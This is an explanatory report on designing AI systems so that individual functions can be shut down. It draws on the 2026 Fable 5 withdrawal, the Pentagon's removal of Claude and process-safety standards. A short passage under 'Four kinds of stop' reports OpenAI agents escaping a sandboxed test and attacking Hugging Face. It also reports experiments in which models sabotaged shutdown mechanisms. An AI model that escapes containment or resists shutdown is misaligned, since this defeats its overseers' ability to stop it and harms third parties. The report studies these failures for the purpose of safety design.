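# Designing AI systems so that part of them can be shut down

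## What it means to switch off part of an AI system

Partial shutdown means stopping a chosen part of an AI system while the rest keeps running. The part may be a single function, a tool the system uses, service to a group of customers, or one of the system's capabilities. Many AI systems can only be switched off entirely, so stopping one faulty or dangerous function also stops the useful ones. An abrupt full shutdown can itself do harm when people depend on a service from hour to hour, as they do with power, water, transport, hospitals and payments.

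### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A case from June 2026 shows how easily a narrow order can lead to a broad shutdown. On June 9, the AI company Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. (A model is the trained network that produces outputs when a computer runs it.) It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said at launch that both versions use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards. When a user asked Fable 5 about certain subjects, including cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-most-capable model, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic could therefore already withhold one capability from the public while leaving the rest of the model on.

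Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, urging Anthropic to pull the model, without success. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Legally, the order was a license requirement. The Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

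Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A check at login would not have been enough anyway. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests also reach a model through companies' internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that forward prompts. Such a request typically includes the customer's account key but nothing that identifies the person using the system.

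Even shutting off a model for everyone took hours. Willison (2026), a software blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Cloud companies also offer Anthropic's models, so Anthropic needed their help to shut off access. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud business told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions.

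Access came back in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to "their foreign national employees", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Access now depended on organization rather than nationality, and a company can check that against its own customer list. Fable 5 stayed off. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud companies to follow. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. This block on a single behavior replaced a shutdown that had covered every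 user for nearly three weeks.

### Scope, and two ways to get it wrong

The scope of a stop is what it covers, which may be one function, tool, customer, region or model version, or everything. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer and left the others on. The government had ordered a stop for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could only stop access for everybody. Its system lacked separability, the property that one function (or here, one group of users) can be stopped without stopping or corrupting another.

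A shutdown can be scoped wrongly by stopping too much. More than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". In the same article, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that a blunt restriction can slow software patching and push people toward less transparent workarounds. Mayer Brown notes that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the directive struck down. Many of these critics had an interest in the product, and they did not quantify the damage. Still, some of the people who lost the model had been using it to find flaws before attackers did, and losing that use was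 a harm however dangerous one thinks the model is.

The opposite error is to stop too little. Had Anthropic blocked only accounts with a foreign address, it would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States and many who reached the model through an American company's software. How much harm that would have done is a matter of dispute. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release. Anthropic answered that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. Its later tests, in which every model it tried reproduced the one working exploit in Amazon's report, support that answer. If Anthropic is right, even a perfectly aimed stop was unnecessary. But that is an argument about whether to stop. The question of scope survives it, because the order did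 not name American users and they lost access all the same. (Officials had first asked for the whole model to come down, so the wide result may not have troubled them.)

The two errors also affect different people. A company that stops too little after a government order breaks the law, while stopping too much affects its customers, to whom Anthropic apologized when it did this. Most companies under such an order would presumably stop too much if they had no way to separate one group from another.

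It is hard to say how often each error happens. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 retained for analysis. This is evidence that AI systems are often not stopped when they should be. It doesn't show how often harmless systems are shut down needlessly, because a collection of harmful incidents would seldom include such cases.

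### What keeps running when the model stops

Suppose a water utility uses AI to reorder treatment chemicals and pay the supplier. The company that built the model and runs it on its own servers is the developer. The utility, which uses the model in its plant, is the deployer. The model reads the stock levels and the supplier's invoice and produces a line of text requesting a payment of $40,000. No money moves until a second piece of software, the harness, reads that text and sends an instruction to the bank. The harness can do this because it holds a credential, which is a password or digital key that lets a program use an account or service. A model and harness that work together through many such steps with little human supervision make up an agent. Perez makes the same distinction with email, where a model can only produce a request to send a message and the program that holds the account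 controls whether it is sent.

Suppose the developer switches the model off at noon, but a payment instruction the harness sent at 11:50 is still waiting in the bank's queue. The bank has no reason to drop it, because to the bank it is a valid order from a customer. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* describes a similar case, in which the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. The same applies to a chemical delivery booked for next week. Once the harness has sent an instruction, carrying it out no longer depends on the model, so somebody has to trace each instruction to wherever it went and either cancel it there or decide to let it stand.

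The harness may also keep running. In Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If the actor leaves, an understudy can take the part, and a harness that loses its connection to one company's model can call another's. Switching models was convenient for an office whose drafting tool stopped working in June, and the error message Willison received pointed users to Opus 4.8. But when an agent is doing harm, the same switch lets it continue after its original model is shut off.

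Nguyen goes further and argues that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, because a harness may be 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit on many computers at once. That worry is reasonable for a harness that nobody controls, but the utility knows where its harness runs. Perez is more hopeful about this ordinary case and argues that conventional measures will stop the harness because it is conventional software. Revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection makes the action fail, whatever the model produces.

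Revoking the bank credential is a partial shutdown. Payments stop, but the model keeps reading stock levels and staff still get a warning when chlorine runs low. The developer could not have stopped only the payments by switching off its model, because that would also have ended the warnings.

### Four kinds of stop

Most of these difficulties arose with machinery long before AI. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, uses that history to distinguish four kinds of stop, which differ in where the difficulty lies.

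An escalator's stop button is a simple kind of off switch. The danger is in plain view, anyone may press the button, and pressing it usually makes people safer. Even so, people sometimes fail to press it when they should, and sometimes press it when they shouldn't. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, with his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall.

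A process plant, such as a refinery, needs a sequenced stop, in which trained operators and automatic protections shut it down in a set order. Stopping is itself dangerous, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can release them. Perez identifies the counterpart in AI as "tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent", such as the utility's queued payment.

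Stopping one train on a railway changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so whoever stops it has to coordinate with others. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop, rather than applying the brakes. This is sensible, but it can still go wrong. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

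Agentic AI needs a distributed stop, one carried out by several parties, because its activity has no single location and the system may resist being halted. The developer, the deployer and the company that runs the servers can each stop only part of it. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in a security test found a way to communicate and escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and ended the attack with its own defenses before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI took four days to work out that the agents were its own.

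How much weight designers should give to AI systems resisting shutdown is debatable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs. In a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, built from realistic and benign situations, resisting shutdown was among the least frequent motives for misbehavior, at about 16 percent. Both results come from staged tests, and models often identify their situation as a possible test. Perez also reports the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. Hospitals and grid operators are likely to face problems of sequence and coordination far more often than resistance, but a shutdown mechanism that relies on the agent's cooperation is still a poor one.

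### The designer's tasks, in order

The designer first maps how the functions depend on each other, because stopping one safely requires knowing which others use it. The designer then separates functions that only inform people, such as the stock warning, from those whose output is carried out, such as the payment. The next step is to choose how much to cut and where, which could be at the model, a tool interface, a server or the power supply. Sometimes the target is a capability inside the model, as cybersecurity was in Fable 5, which requires different methods.

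The stop also needs a restart procedure and a shutdown sequence that ends in a safe state, where the system causes no further harm and staff can leave it as it is. While the part is off, a weaker model, fixed rules or people have to do its work. The designer can then decide who may order a stop and on what evidence, and check that decision against the law, which several bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would change. Finally, the designer has to test that the chosen part stops and that everything else keeps running.

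## Finding out what else stops when one function is stopped

Stopping one AI function can also stop others that use its output, its model, its key or its server. A dependency map is a drawing of these connections. Making one takes some care, because several features of ordinary systems spread a stop further than intended or undo it.

### Why one function is hard to stop on its own

The simplest obstacle is a shared key. A company that buys access to a model receives a key, which it can easily copy into every program that needs the model. Revoking the key then stops all of them. Giving each program its own key solves this, but the programs may still depend on the same model. A customer that ran ten functions on Fable 5 in June 2026, each with its own key, would have lost all ten when Anthropic withdrew the model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several supposedly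 independent parts at once.

One function may also depend on another's output. Suppose one program forecasts tomorrow's water demand hour by hour, and another reads the forecast at 5 a.m. to schedule the pumps. If someone stops the forecast, the scheduler may stop as well. It may instead use yesterday's forecast, or treat the missing numbers as zero demand and leave the pumps off. These errors can be worse than a stop, because nobody gets an alarm.

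Software designed to stay running can also be hard to stop. It often has a supervising program that checks each service and starts a new copy if one stops responding, which engineers call failover. Unless there is a way to signal a deliberate stop, the supervisor responds as if the service had failed and restarts it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on why some systems are hard to shut down, describes how software engineers work to remove any single point of failure, and even plan for someone pulling out the power supply. Stopping such a system requires finding and shutting down every copy. The Indian Express (2026) describes the same difficulty with commercial AI, which runs in many data centers with their own backup systems. For a single function, the remedy is usually to disable the automatic restart before stopping it.

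Staff can only stop AI they know about. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with counterparts in six other countries, warns that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A utility that buys a new pump controller may therefore be running a model that its staff have no record of. CISA advises operators to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to find out where the vendor hosts its models. It also wants contracts to give the operator control over disabling AI features.

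The US Defense Department ran into the inventory problem in March 2026, after ordering its units and contractors to stop using Anthropic's models. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said in Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain, and might not even be able to rule out open-source code that originated there.

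Finally, the older way of working may be gone. A utility that has let AI schedule its pumps for five years may have deleted the rules it used before, and the operators who knew them may have retired. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), some Pentagon staff still had an older method and went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

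### Drawing the map and tracing a stop

The map starts as a list of every AI function. CISA sorts AI uses by the levels of an industrial plant, which is a convenient order to search in. Sensors and valves are at the bottom. Next are the local controllers, which each regulate a single process, and some of these controllers run small predictive models. Above them are the control-room systems, the site-wide systems that help plan maintenance, and the business networks. CISA places predictive models mostly at the plant levels, while it places large language models, which generate text, mostly in the business networks.

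For each function, the designer lists everything it needs to work, such as a model, a key, a server, a network connection and any data from other functions. The designer draws an arrow from each item to the function and notes beside it how long the function can keep working without the item and what it does after that. Counting arrows is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI failures might spread, observe that a minor fault in a critical service can matter more than a major one in an isolated part.

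To trace a stop, the designer marks everything it hits directly. The designer then marks any function that needs a marked item and has no substitute for it, and repeats this until a pass marks nothing new. The same procedure can be written as a formula. Each function has a list of needs, and each need has one or more sources that can meet it. If S(0) is the set of items that the stop hits directly, then

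S(k+1) = S(k) ∪ {every function with at least one need whose sources all lie in S(k)}.

The procedure always ends because the set can only grow and the number of functions is finite. The functions in the final set are the ones that will actually stop.

Staff use a second trace to find damage that has already happened. If the forecast was wrong for six hours before anyone stopped it, every function that read it during those hours may have acted on bad numbers. A substitute can't correct those earlier actions, so staff have to check each of those functions and whatever used their output.

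Tracing what a substitute depends on shows whether it is independent of the function it replaces. If both rely on the same key, server or network, a fault there will disable both. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same reasoning to safeguards and conclude that the number of safeguards matters less than the dependencies they share.

### A water utility with ten functions

The water utility from the earlier example now has ten AI functions, which all call one developer's model with the same key. One morning the demand forecast comes out far too low. The forecasting program runs on a contractor's server and the contractor isn't answering the phone, so the utility can stop the forecast only by revoking the key. The table compares three designs.

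| Function | What it needs from another function | One shared key | Separate keys | Separate keys, stored forecast and rule-based scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Nothing | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Pump scheduling | Demand forecast | Stops | Stops | Continues on fixed rules |
| Pressure settings | Demand forecast | Stops | Stops | Continues on stored forecast |
| Leak detection | Nothing | Stops | Continues | Continues |
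| Pump fault prediction | Nothing | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Water-quality summaries | Nothing | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Chemical stock warnings | Nothing | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Chemical orders | Stock warnings | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Supplier payments | Chemical orders | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Customer enquiries | Nothing | Stops | Continues | Continues |
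| **Functions lost** | | **10** | **3** | **1** |

With the shared key, the utility loses all ten functions, including leak detection and the chlorine warnings, which have nothing to do with the forecast. Separate keys cut the loss to three. Pump scheduling and pressure settings still stop, because both need to know tomorrow's demand. (In a real plant, leak detection might compare the measured flow with the forecast. That would make it a fourth loss, and it is easy to overlook until someone draws the map.)

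In the third design, the utility stores the last forecast that passed a plausibility check and keeps a simple scheduler that starts a pump when a tank falls below 40 percent and stops it at 90 percent. When forecasting is stopped, pressure settings use the stored forecast, the pumps follow the scheduler's rules, and the utility loses only the forecast. But the stored forecast will be wrong if a heat wave arrives, and the fixed rules may run the pumps when electricity is expensive. The map should therefore record how long each substitute is good enough, which for the stored forecast might be two days.

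These counts apply only to a stop at the forecast's key. If the developer withdraws the model instead, separate keys make no difference. Even the third design then loses nine functions, because the program that turns the stored forecast into pressure settings also calls the model. Only the pumps keep running, because their rules run on the plant's own controller. The designer therefore has to repeat the trace for every stop site, meaning anywhere in the system that someone might apply a stop.

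### Deriving constraints from hazards

A map shows which dependencies exist, but the designer still has to decide which ones are acceptable. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers in safety-critical industries have used over recent decades, helps by working backward from the harm. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works, whereas many older methods look for parts that break. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, consider STPA better suited to AI because an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still cause harm. At the utility, a tank could run dry even if the stop worked and the scheduler shut down exactly as its programmers intended.

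*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method in four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. If the hazard is that the pumps have no valid schedule, the constraint is that they must always have one, whether or not the forecast is running. Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running downward and feedback upward.

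Next, the analysts ask how each command could create a hazard. With a stop command, nobody may give it, or somebody may give it when the system should keep running. It may come too early, too late or out of order, or staff may lift it too soon or leave it in place too long. In the last step, the analysts look for the causes. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety team correctly decides to kill an AI agent, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the agent produces harmful output in the meantime.

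Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company with a coding agent that can change the company's own software. One of the eight hazards they found was a deployment whose dependencies prevent the company from safely shutting it down or returning to an earlier version. They require that no such dependency exist at any point during operation. If one appears, the company must detect it and restore the ability to shut down the deployment before the agent continues with safety-relevant actions. If the failure has already caused losses, the company must stop the agent by other means, such as isolating it from the network or revoking its credentials, and then remove the dependency before using the agent again.

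The paper derives these constraints for its own case, and STPA does not prescribe them. The analysis uses public documents, and the paper acknowledges that other analysts could draw the system differently and find different hazards. But the shutdown constraint has little to do with coding, and it also applies to the water utility. It allows pump scheduling to use the forecast, but it rules out a design in which turning off the forecast leaves the pumps without a schedule, as happens with the shared key and with separate keys alone. The rule-based scheduler satisfies the constraint as long as it works.

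The utility also has to keep meeting the constraint as the system changes. Someone may connect a new program to the forecast without updating the map. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to an agent's permissions can accumulate over months, and how a model upgrade can change the agent's behavior overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old model. The utility could require a named substitute before anyone connects another function to the forecast, and could repeat the trace after each upgrade.

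### Could dependence make shutdown impossible?

All of this assumes that organizations will keep their alternatives. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect competition to make organizations give them up. Companies that don't let AI guide their decisions fall behind companies that do, and once AI sets the pace of business, keeping up requires still more AI. The systems start with emails and administrative tasks, and later supervise departments and manage supply chains too complex for any person. The paper calls the final stage "irreversible entanglement". By then, removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse, and people would no longer have the skills to take over. Governments could not remove AI from their armed forces either, because a military without it would be outmatched.

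*Can't we just unplug it?* lists dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to unplug. The others are rapid growth in power, danger that people fail to notice, redundancy, the ability to defend itself and the ability to spread. People whose livelihood or comfort depends on a service have a reason to oppose switching it off, so the people who would have to agree on a shutdown may never do so. The essay predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems will also create resistance, perhaps as much as economic need does.

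The entanglement argument and the point about opposition both concern the disruption that stopping AI would cause. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. The comparison is fair for a total shutdown, but grid operators can cut power to single districts to save the rest of the network. A society that could not safely switch off all its AI might still be able to switch off one function at a time.

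Staff may leave a function running because they are technically unable to stop it or because they are unwilling to. They may be unable because it sits inside a device with no off switch, or because new copies start faster than anyone can find them. They are unwilling if they could stop it but think they would lose too much by doing so. The utility with a shared key can stop its forecast in a minute, but it might hesitate because it would also lose nine other functions. Separate keys would remove most of the reason to hesitate. Unwillingness can also be sound judgment, when stopping the function would do more harm than the fault.

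Sienicki and Sienicki accept that dependence can weaken control without anyone losing formal authority. An organization may have the legal right and the physical access to switch a system off, yet leave it running because it has no workable alternative. They deny that this is inevitable, because independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over make stopping easier and allow the organization to take the work back in practice.

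The reply shows how delegation could stay reversible but contains no data on whether organizations will pay for it. Alternatives cost money, so a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to drop them. This pressure is probably weaker for a water utility, which usually has no competitors but still has a budget to meet.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some evidence of how disruptive removing an AI system can be in practice. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model authorized for classified work. An official quoted in Fortune (2026) called the discovery of this dependence "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

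Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on the model takes much longer. Air Force Times reported that Palantir, which makes the military's Maven intelligence and targeting platform, would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

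Some of the delay was deliberate. According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Newsmax reported that a Pentagon memo of March 6 allowed exemptions for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative". But it also directed officials to prioritize removing Anthropic's products from systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defense, so a system's importance was not enough to justify more time.

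The department missed its deadline by more than a month. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that Michael called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. In early October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson confirmed this in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). They also described Claude as part of Maven, which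 is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that the Maven work had moved months earlier.

The removal took a little over seven months. People in these reports describe cost, reluctance and slow certification, but nobody describes a system that staff tried and failed to switch off. Turner's doubt about whether vendors could prove they had removed everything comes closest to a technical inability. This counts against the claim that dependence makes shutdown impossible, but the evidence is limited because the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models and so still depended on AI. It also had several large companies ready to sell it a substitute, which many infrastructure operators may not have.

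Seven months would also be far too long in an emergency. The Pentagon could presumably have cut off access to Claude much sooner, but it would have lost a tool for intelligence analysis during a war, and a replacement still awaiting certification would not have reduced that loss.

CISA's guidance shows where AI is likely to be used in power, water and other infrastructure, but it mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no figures for how many operators use AI or could manage without it. CISA warns that staff who rely too heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment manually, and reports that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices. Both points are consistent with the early stages of the process that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but they don't show that removing AI from infrastructure would already risk collapse.

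Following CISA's advice would keep a plant well short of that point. CISA says every AI-enabled process should have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. In most of its examples, AI also informs people and does not act on the equipment. A model may flag early signs of a failing machine, predict when it will need maintenance or recommend an action to an operator. If staff stop one of these functions, they lose a warning or a recommendation, but the equipment can keep running.

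## Separating the functions that advise from the functions that command

An advisory function, such as the water utility's warning that chlorine is running low, informs a person or another system but changes nothing by itself. A directive function produces output that equipment or another organization carries out, such as a valve setting, a payment or a dispatch order. Stopping a directive function takes more care, because staff first have to know what will take over its task, such as setting the valve.

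### Four grades of authority

Many functions fall between advising and commanding. Suppose an AI function at the utility works out how far to open the inlet valve of a storage tank. At the lowest level of authority, it suggests a setting, and an operator who agrees sets the valve with separate controls. At the next level, it prepares the command and sends it once the operator approves. It may instead announce the command and send it after five minutes unless the operator vetoes it. At the highest level, it acts alone, and the operator learns of the change from the log.

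Approval and veto can look alike on a screen, but when the operator is out of the room, the system holds a command that needs approval and sends one that only a veto would stop. The order of shutdown matters for the same reason. If staff shut down the operator's screen before the command path, a function that people could veto acts without oversight until the command path is shut down too.

A designer can let staff change the grade while the system runs. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, describes a switch that turns an AI component on or off, with its decisions either executed automatically or reviewed first by a human expert. If the valve function performed badly one night, the utility could require approval for its later decisions, and the operator would still get its suggestions. The pattern also includes a way to return the system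 to its state before a decision, which can restore a valve setting but can't recover water that has already overflowed the tank.

### When the label is wrong

A function's grade depends on how its output is used, not on its name. The utility's demand forecast is a list of numbers that a vendor could reasonably sell as decision support, but the pump scheduler acts on those numbers without anyone reviewing them. A wrong forecast therefore moves water just as a wrong command would. A setting can also turn advice into commands, for instance if a technician ticked "accept recommended values" during a busy week and forgot about it.

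The dependency map is a better guide than the label to whether a function is advisory or directive. The designer follows the arrows from each function to the equipment, the bank or whatever else can act on its output. If any path has no person or independent check that can refuse the output, the designer should treat the function as directive.

A human at the controls can also make a directive function look advisory. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its control system. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes how the system interpreted what the pilot wanted and achieved it with a different combination of control surfaces and engine thrust, so that the pilot could fly normally even after the aircraft lost some of those surfaces. The pilot was in charge, but the network's output changed the commands that reached the aircraft.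 Switching it off in flight would have changed how the aircraft responded to the stick.

Ladkin uses this case to criticize ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems. The report describes an AI component as a model plus an algorithm that uses it to produce an output such as a prediction. An adaptive flight controller produces commands to actuators, and Ladkin considers this an "irreconcilable difference" that keeps the report's analysis from applying to such a controller. The difference may be smaller than that phrase suggests, because the report includes outputs other than predictions, as Ladkin acknowledges. Even so, evidence that a forecast is right on 95 days out of 100 does not show what the pumps will do on the other five.

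### Five conditions for separability

Staff can stop the commands and keep the advice, or stop both and keep the plant running, only if the designer built the system to allow this. The table applies five conditions to the utility's tank. Staff should run these tests on a test rig before running them on a tank that supplies customers.

| Condition | Fault when it is missing | Test that reveals the fault |
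|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials and interfaces for advice and commands | Revoking the AI's right to move the valve also blanks the operator's level display, because both use one login | Revoke the command credential and check that advice still arrives. Then send a valve command with the advisory credential and check that the valve controller refuses it |
| A command path that works without the AI | The button on the operator's screen sends its request through the AI service, so nobody can move the valve once the AI stops | Switch off the AI service and have an operator open and close the valve |
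| Separate stored state | The valve controller keeps using settings that the AI wrote before the stop | Let the AI change a setting, stop it, restart the valve controller and check that it loads the last settings staff approved |
| No automatic acceptance of advice | A suggestion that nobody has read moves the valve | Insert a wrong but harmless suggestion, leave it unanswered and check that the valve stays where it is |
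| Independent sensing for the safety layer | One faulty gauge hides the rising level from both the AI and the safety system | Freeze the AI's gauge reading at 3.0 m, raise the real level and check that the safety system still closes the valve |

Shared stored state is probably the easiest of these faults to miss, because everything appears to work after the stop. Suppose the AI has adjusted the valve controller's settings a little each week since the autumn. When staff stop the AI in March, the controller keeps using its latest settings, including any errors. The remedy is to keep a copy of the last approved settings where the AI has no write access.

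Adding a second gauge doesn't guarantee independent sensing, because two gauges of the same make on the same pipe can clog together. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, notes that in nuclear plants the main concern about common-cause failure in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defense is to use different designs. For the tank, the utility might give the AI a pressure gauge and the safety system a float switch.

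### The separate safety system in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants dealt with a version of this problem long before they had AI. IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps the plant in its normal range, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a set limit. The safety system has its own sensors, logic solver (the computer that determines whether to act) and final elements such as shutoff valves. As a tank fills, the control system regulates the level first. A diagram in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows what happens if the level keeps rising: an alarm prompts the operator to act, then the safety system shuts the process down, and a mechanical device is the last protection.

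Most plants do not build their ordinary control system to the standard's safety requirements. In that case IEC (2003) requires enough separation and independence that the control system cannot compromise the safety system. Several other clauses follow from this:

- Designers must assess whether one fault could disable several layers of protection at once.
- Once the safety system has put the process in a safe state, the process normally stays there until someone resets it.
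- Staff normally need a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that does not go through the logic solver.
- If the failure of a shared sensor or valve would both create the danger and disable the protection, designers may share it only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

The standard also limits how much designers may rely on ordinary control. If they count it as a layer of protection, they must assume it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. For example, if a tank would overflow once a year without protection, they can't assume that the control system alone will reduce this to once in ten years. An AI function that sets the inlet valve belongs on the control side, so it should get no more credit than that. One clause of the 2003 edition mentions AI directly. If designers want to use a general-purpose logic solver for functions at the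 second of the standard's four safety levels because it has a good record elsewhere, an assessment must show that it does not use AI. This rule covers only one route to approval and does not forbid AI elsewhere in the plant.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives the reasons for keeping control and safety systems separate. Separate systems share fewer faults, the safety system is easier to check and secure, and staff can change the control system without disturbing the safety system. The last reason matters most for AI. Plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems, and a utility that uses a commercial model may get a new version every few months. If the systems are separate, the utility can accept the new version without reapproving the safety system.

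Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American counterpart of the standards committee since 1994, also argues for keeping the two systems separate. If a plant combined them, everything in the control system would have to meet the safety rules, and staff would need formal approval each time they changed a set point. Marszal thinks this would generally make a plant impossible to run.

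In practice the separation is often partial. The 61508 Association describes a range of designs, from "air-gapped" systems with separate networks, workstations and often suppliers, to "common" ones in which control and safety run in the same logic solver. In 2017 it considered air-gapped designs a legacy concept. Integrated designs, with separate logic solvers on a shared network, were spreading, and common designs were still few. The more the control and safety systems share, the more a plant has to do to demonstrate their independence, with separate documentation, separate test procedures and preferably separate engineering teams. According to Marszal, the standard begins to weaken the separation requirement in the same sentence that introduces it, and later clauses weaken it further.

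Even in a plant that separates them well, the control system routinely sends the safety system bypasses, which disable a protection for maintenance, and resets, which end a shutdown. An AI function that could send either one could defeat the safety system without changing its logic, so the utility should not authorize the AI's credential to send either.

IEC 61511 protects the tank from a faulty AI function by shutting the inlet, but the AI may still be running. This prevents an overflow, but the utility can no longer fill the tank, when it would have preferred to lose only the AI.

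### Simplex: handing control to something simpler

The Simplex architecture replaces a faulty controller before the safety system has to act. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a dissertation written under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) treats it as a general technique for combining two algorithms, one chosen for its safety and the other for its features.

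*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the Simplex architecture to neural networks. A complex controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the equipment. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor tracks the state of the equipment and selects which controller runs it.

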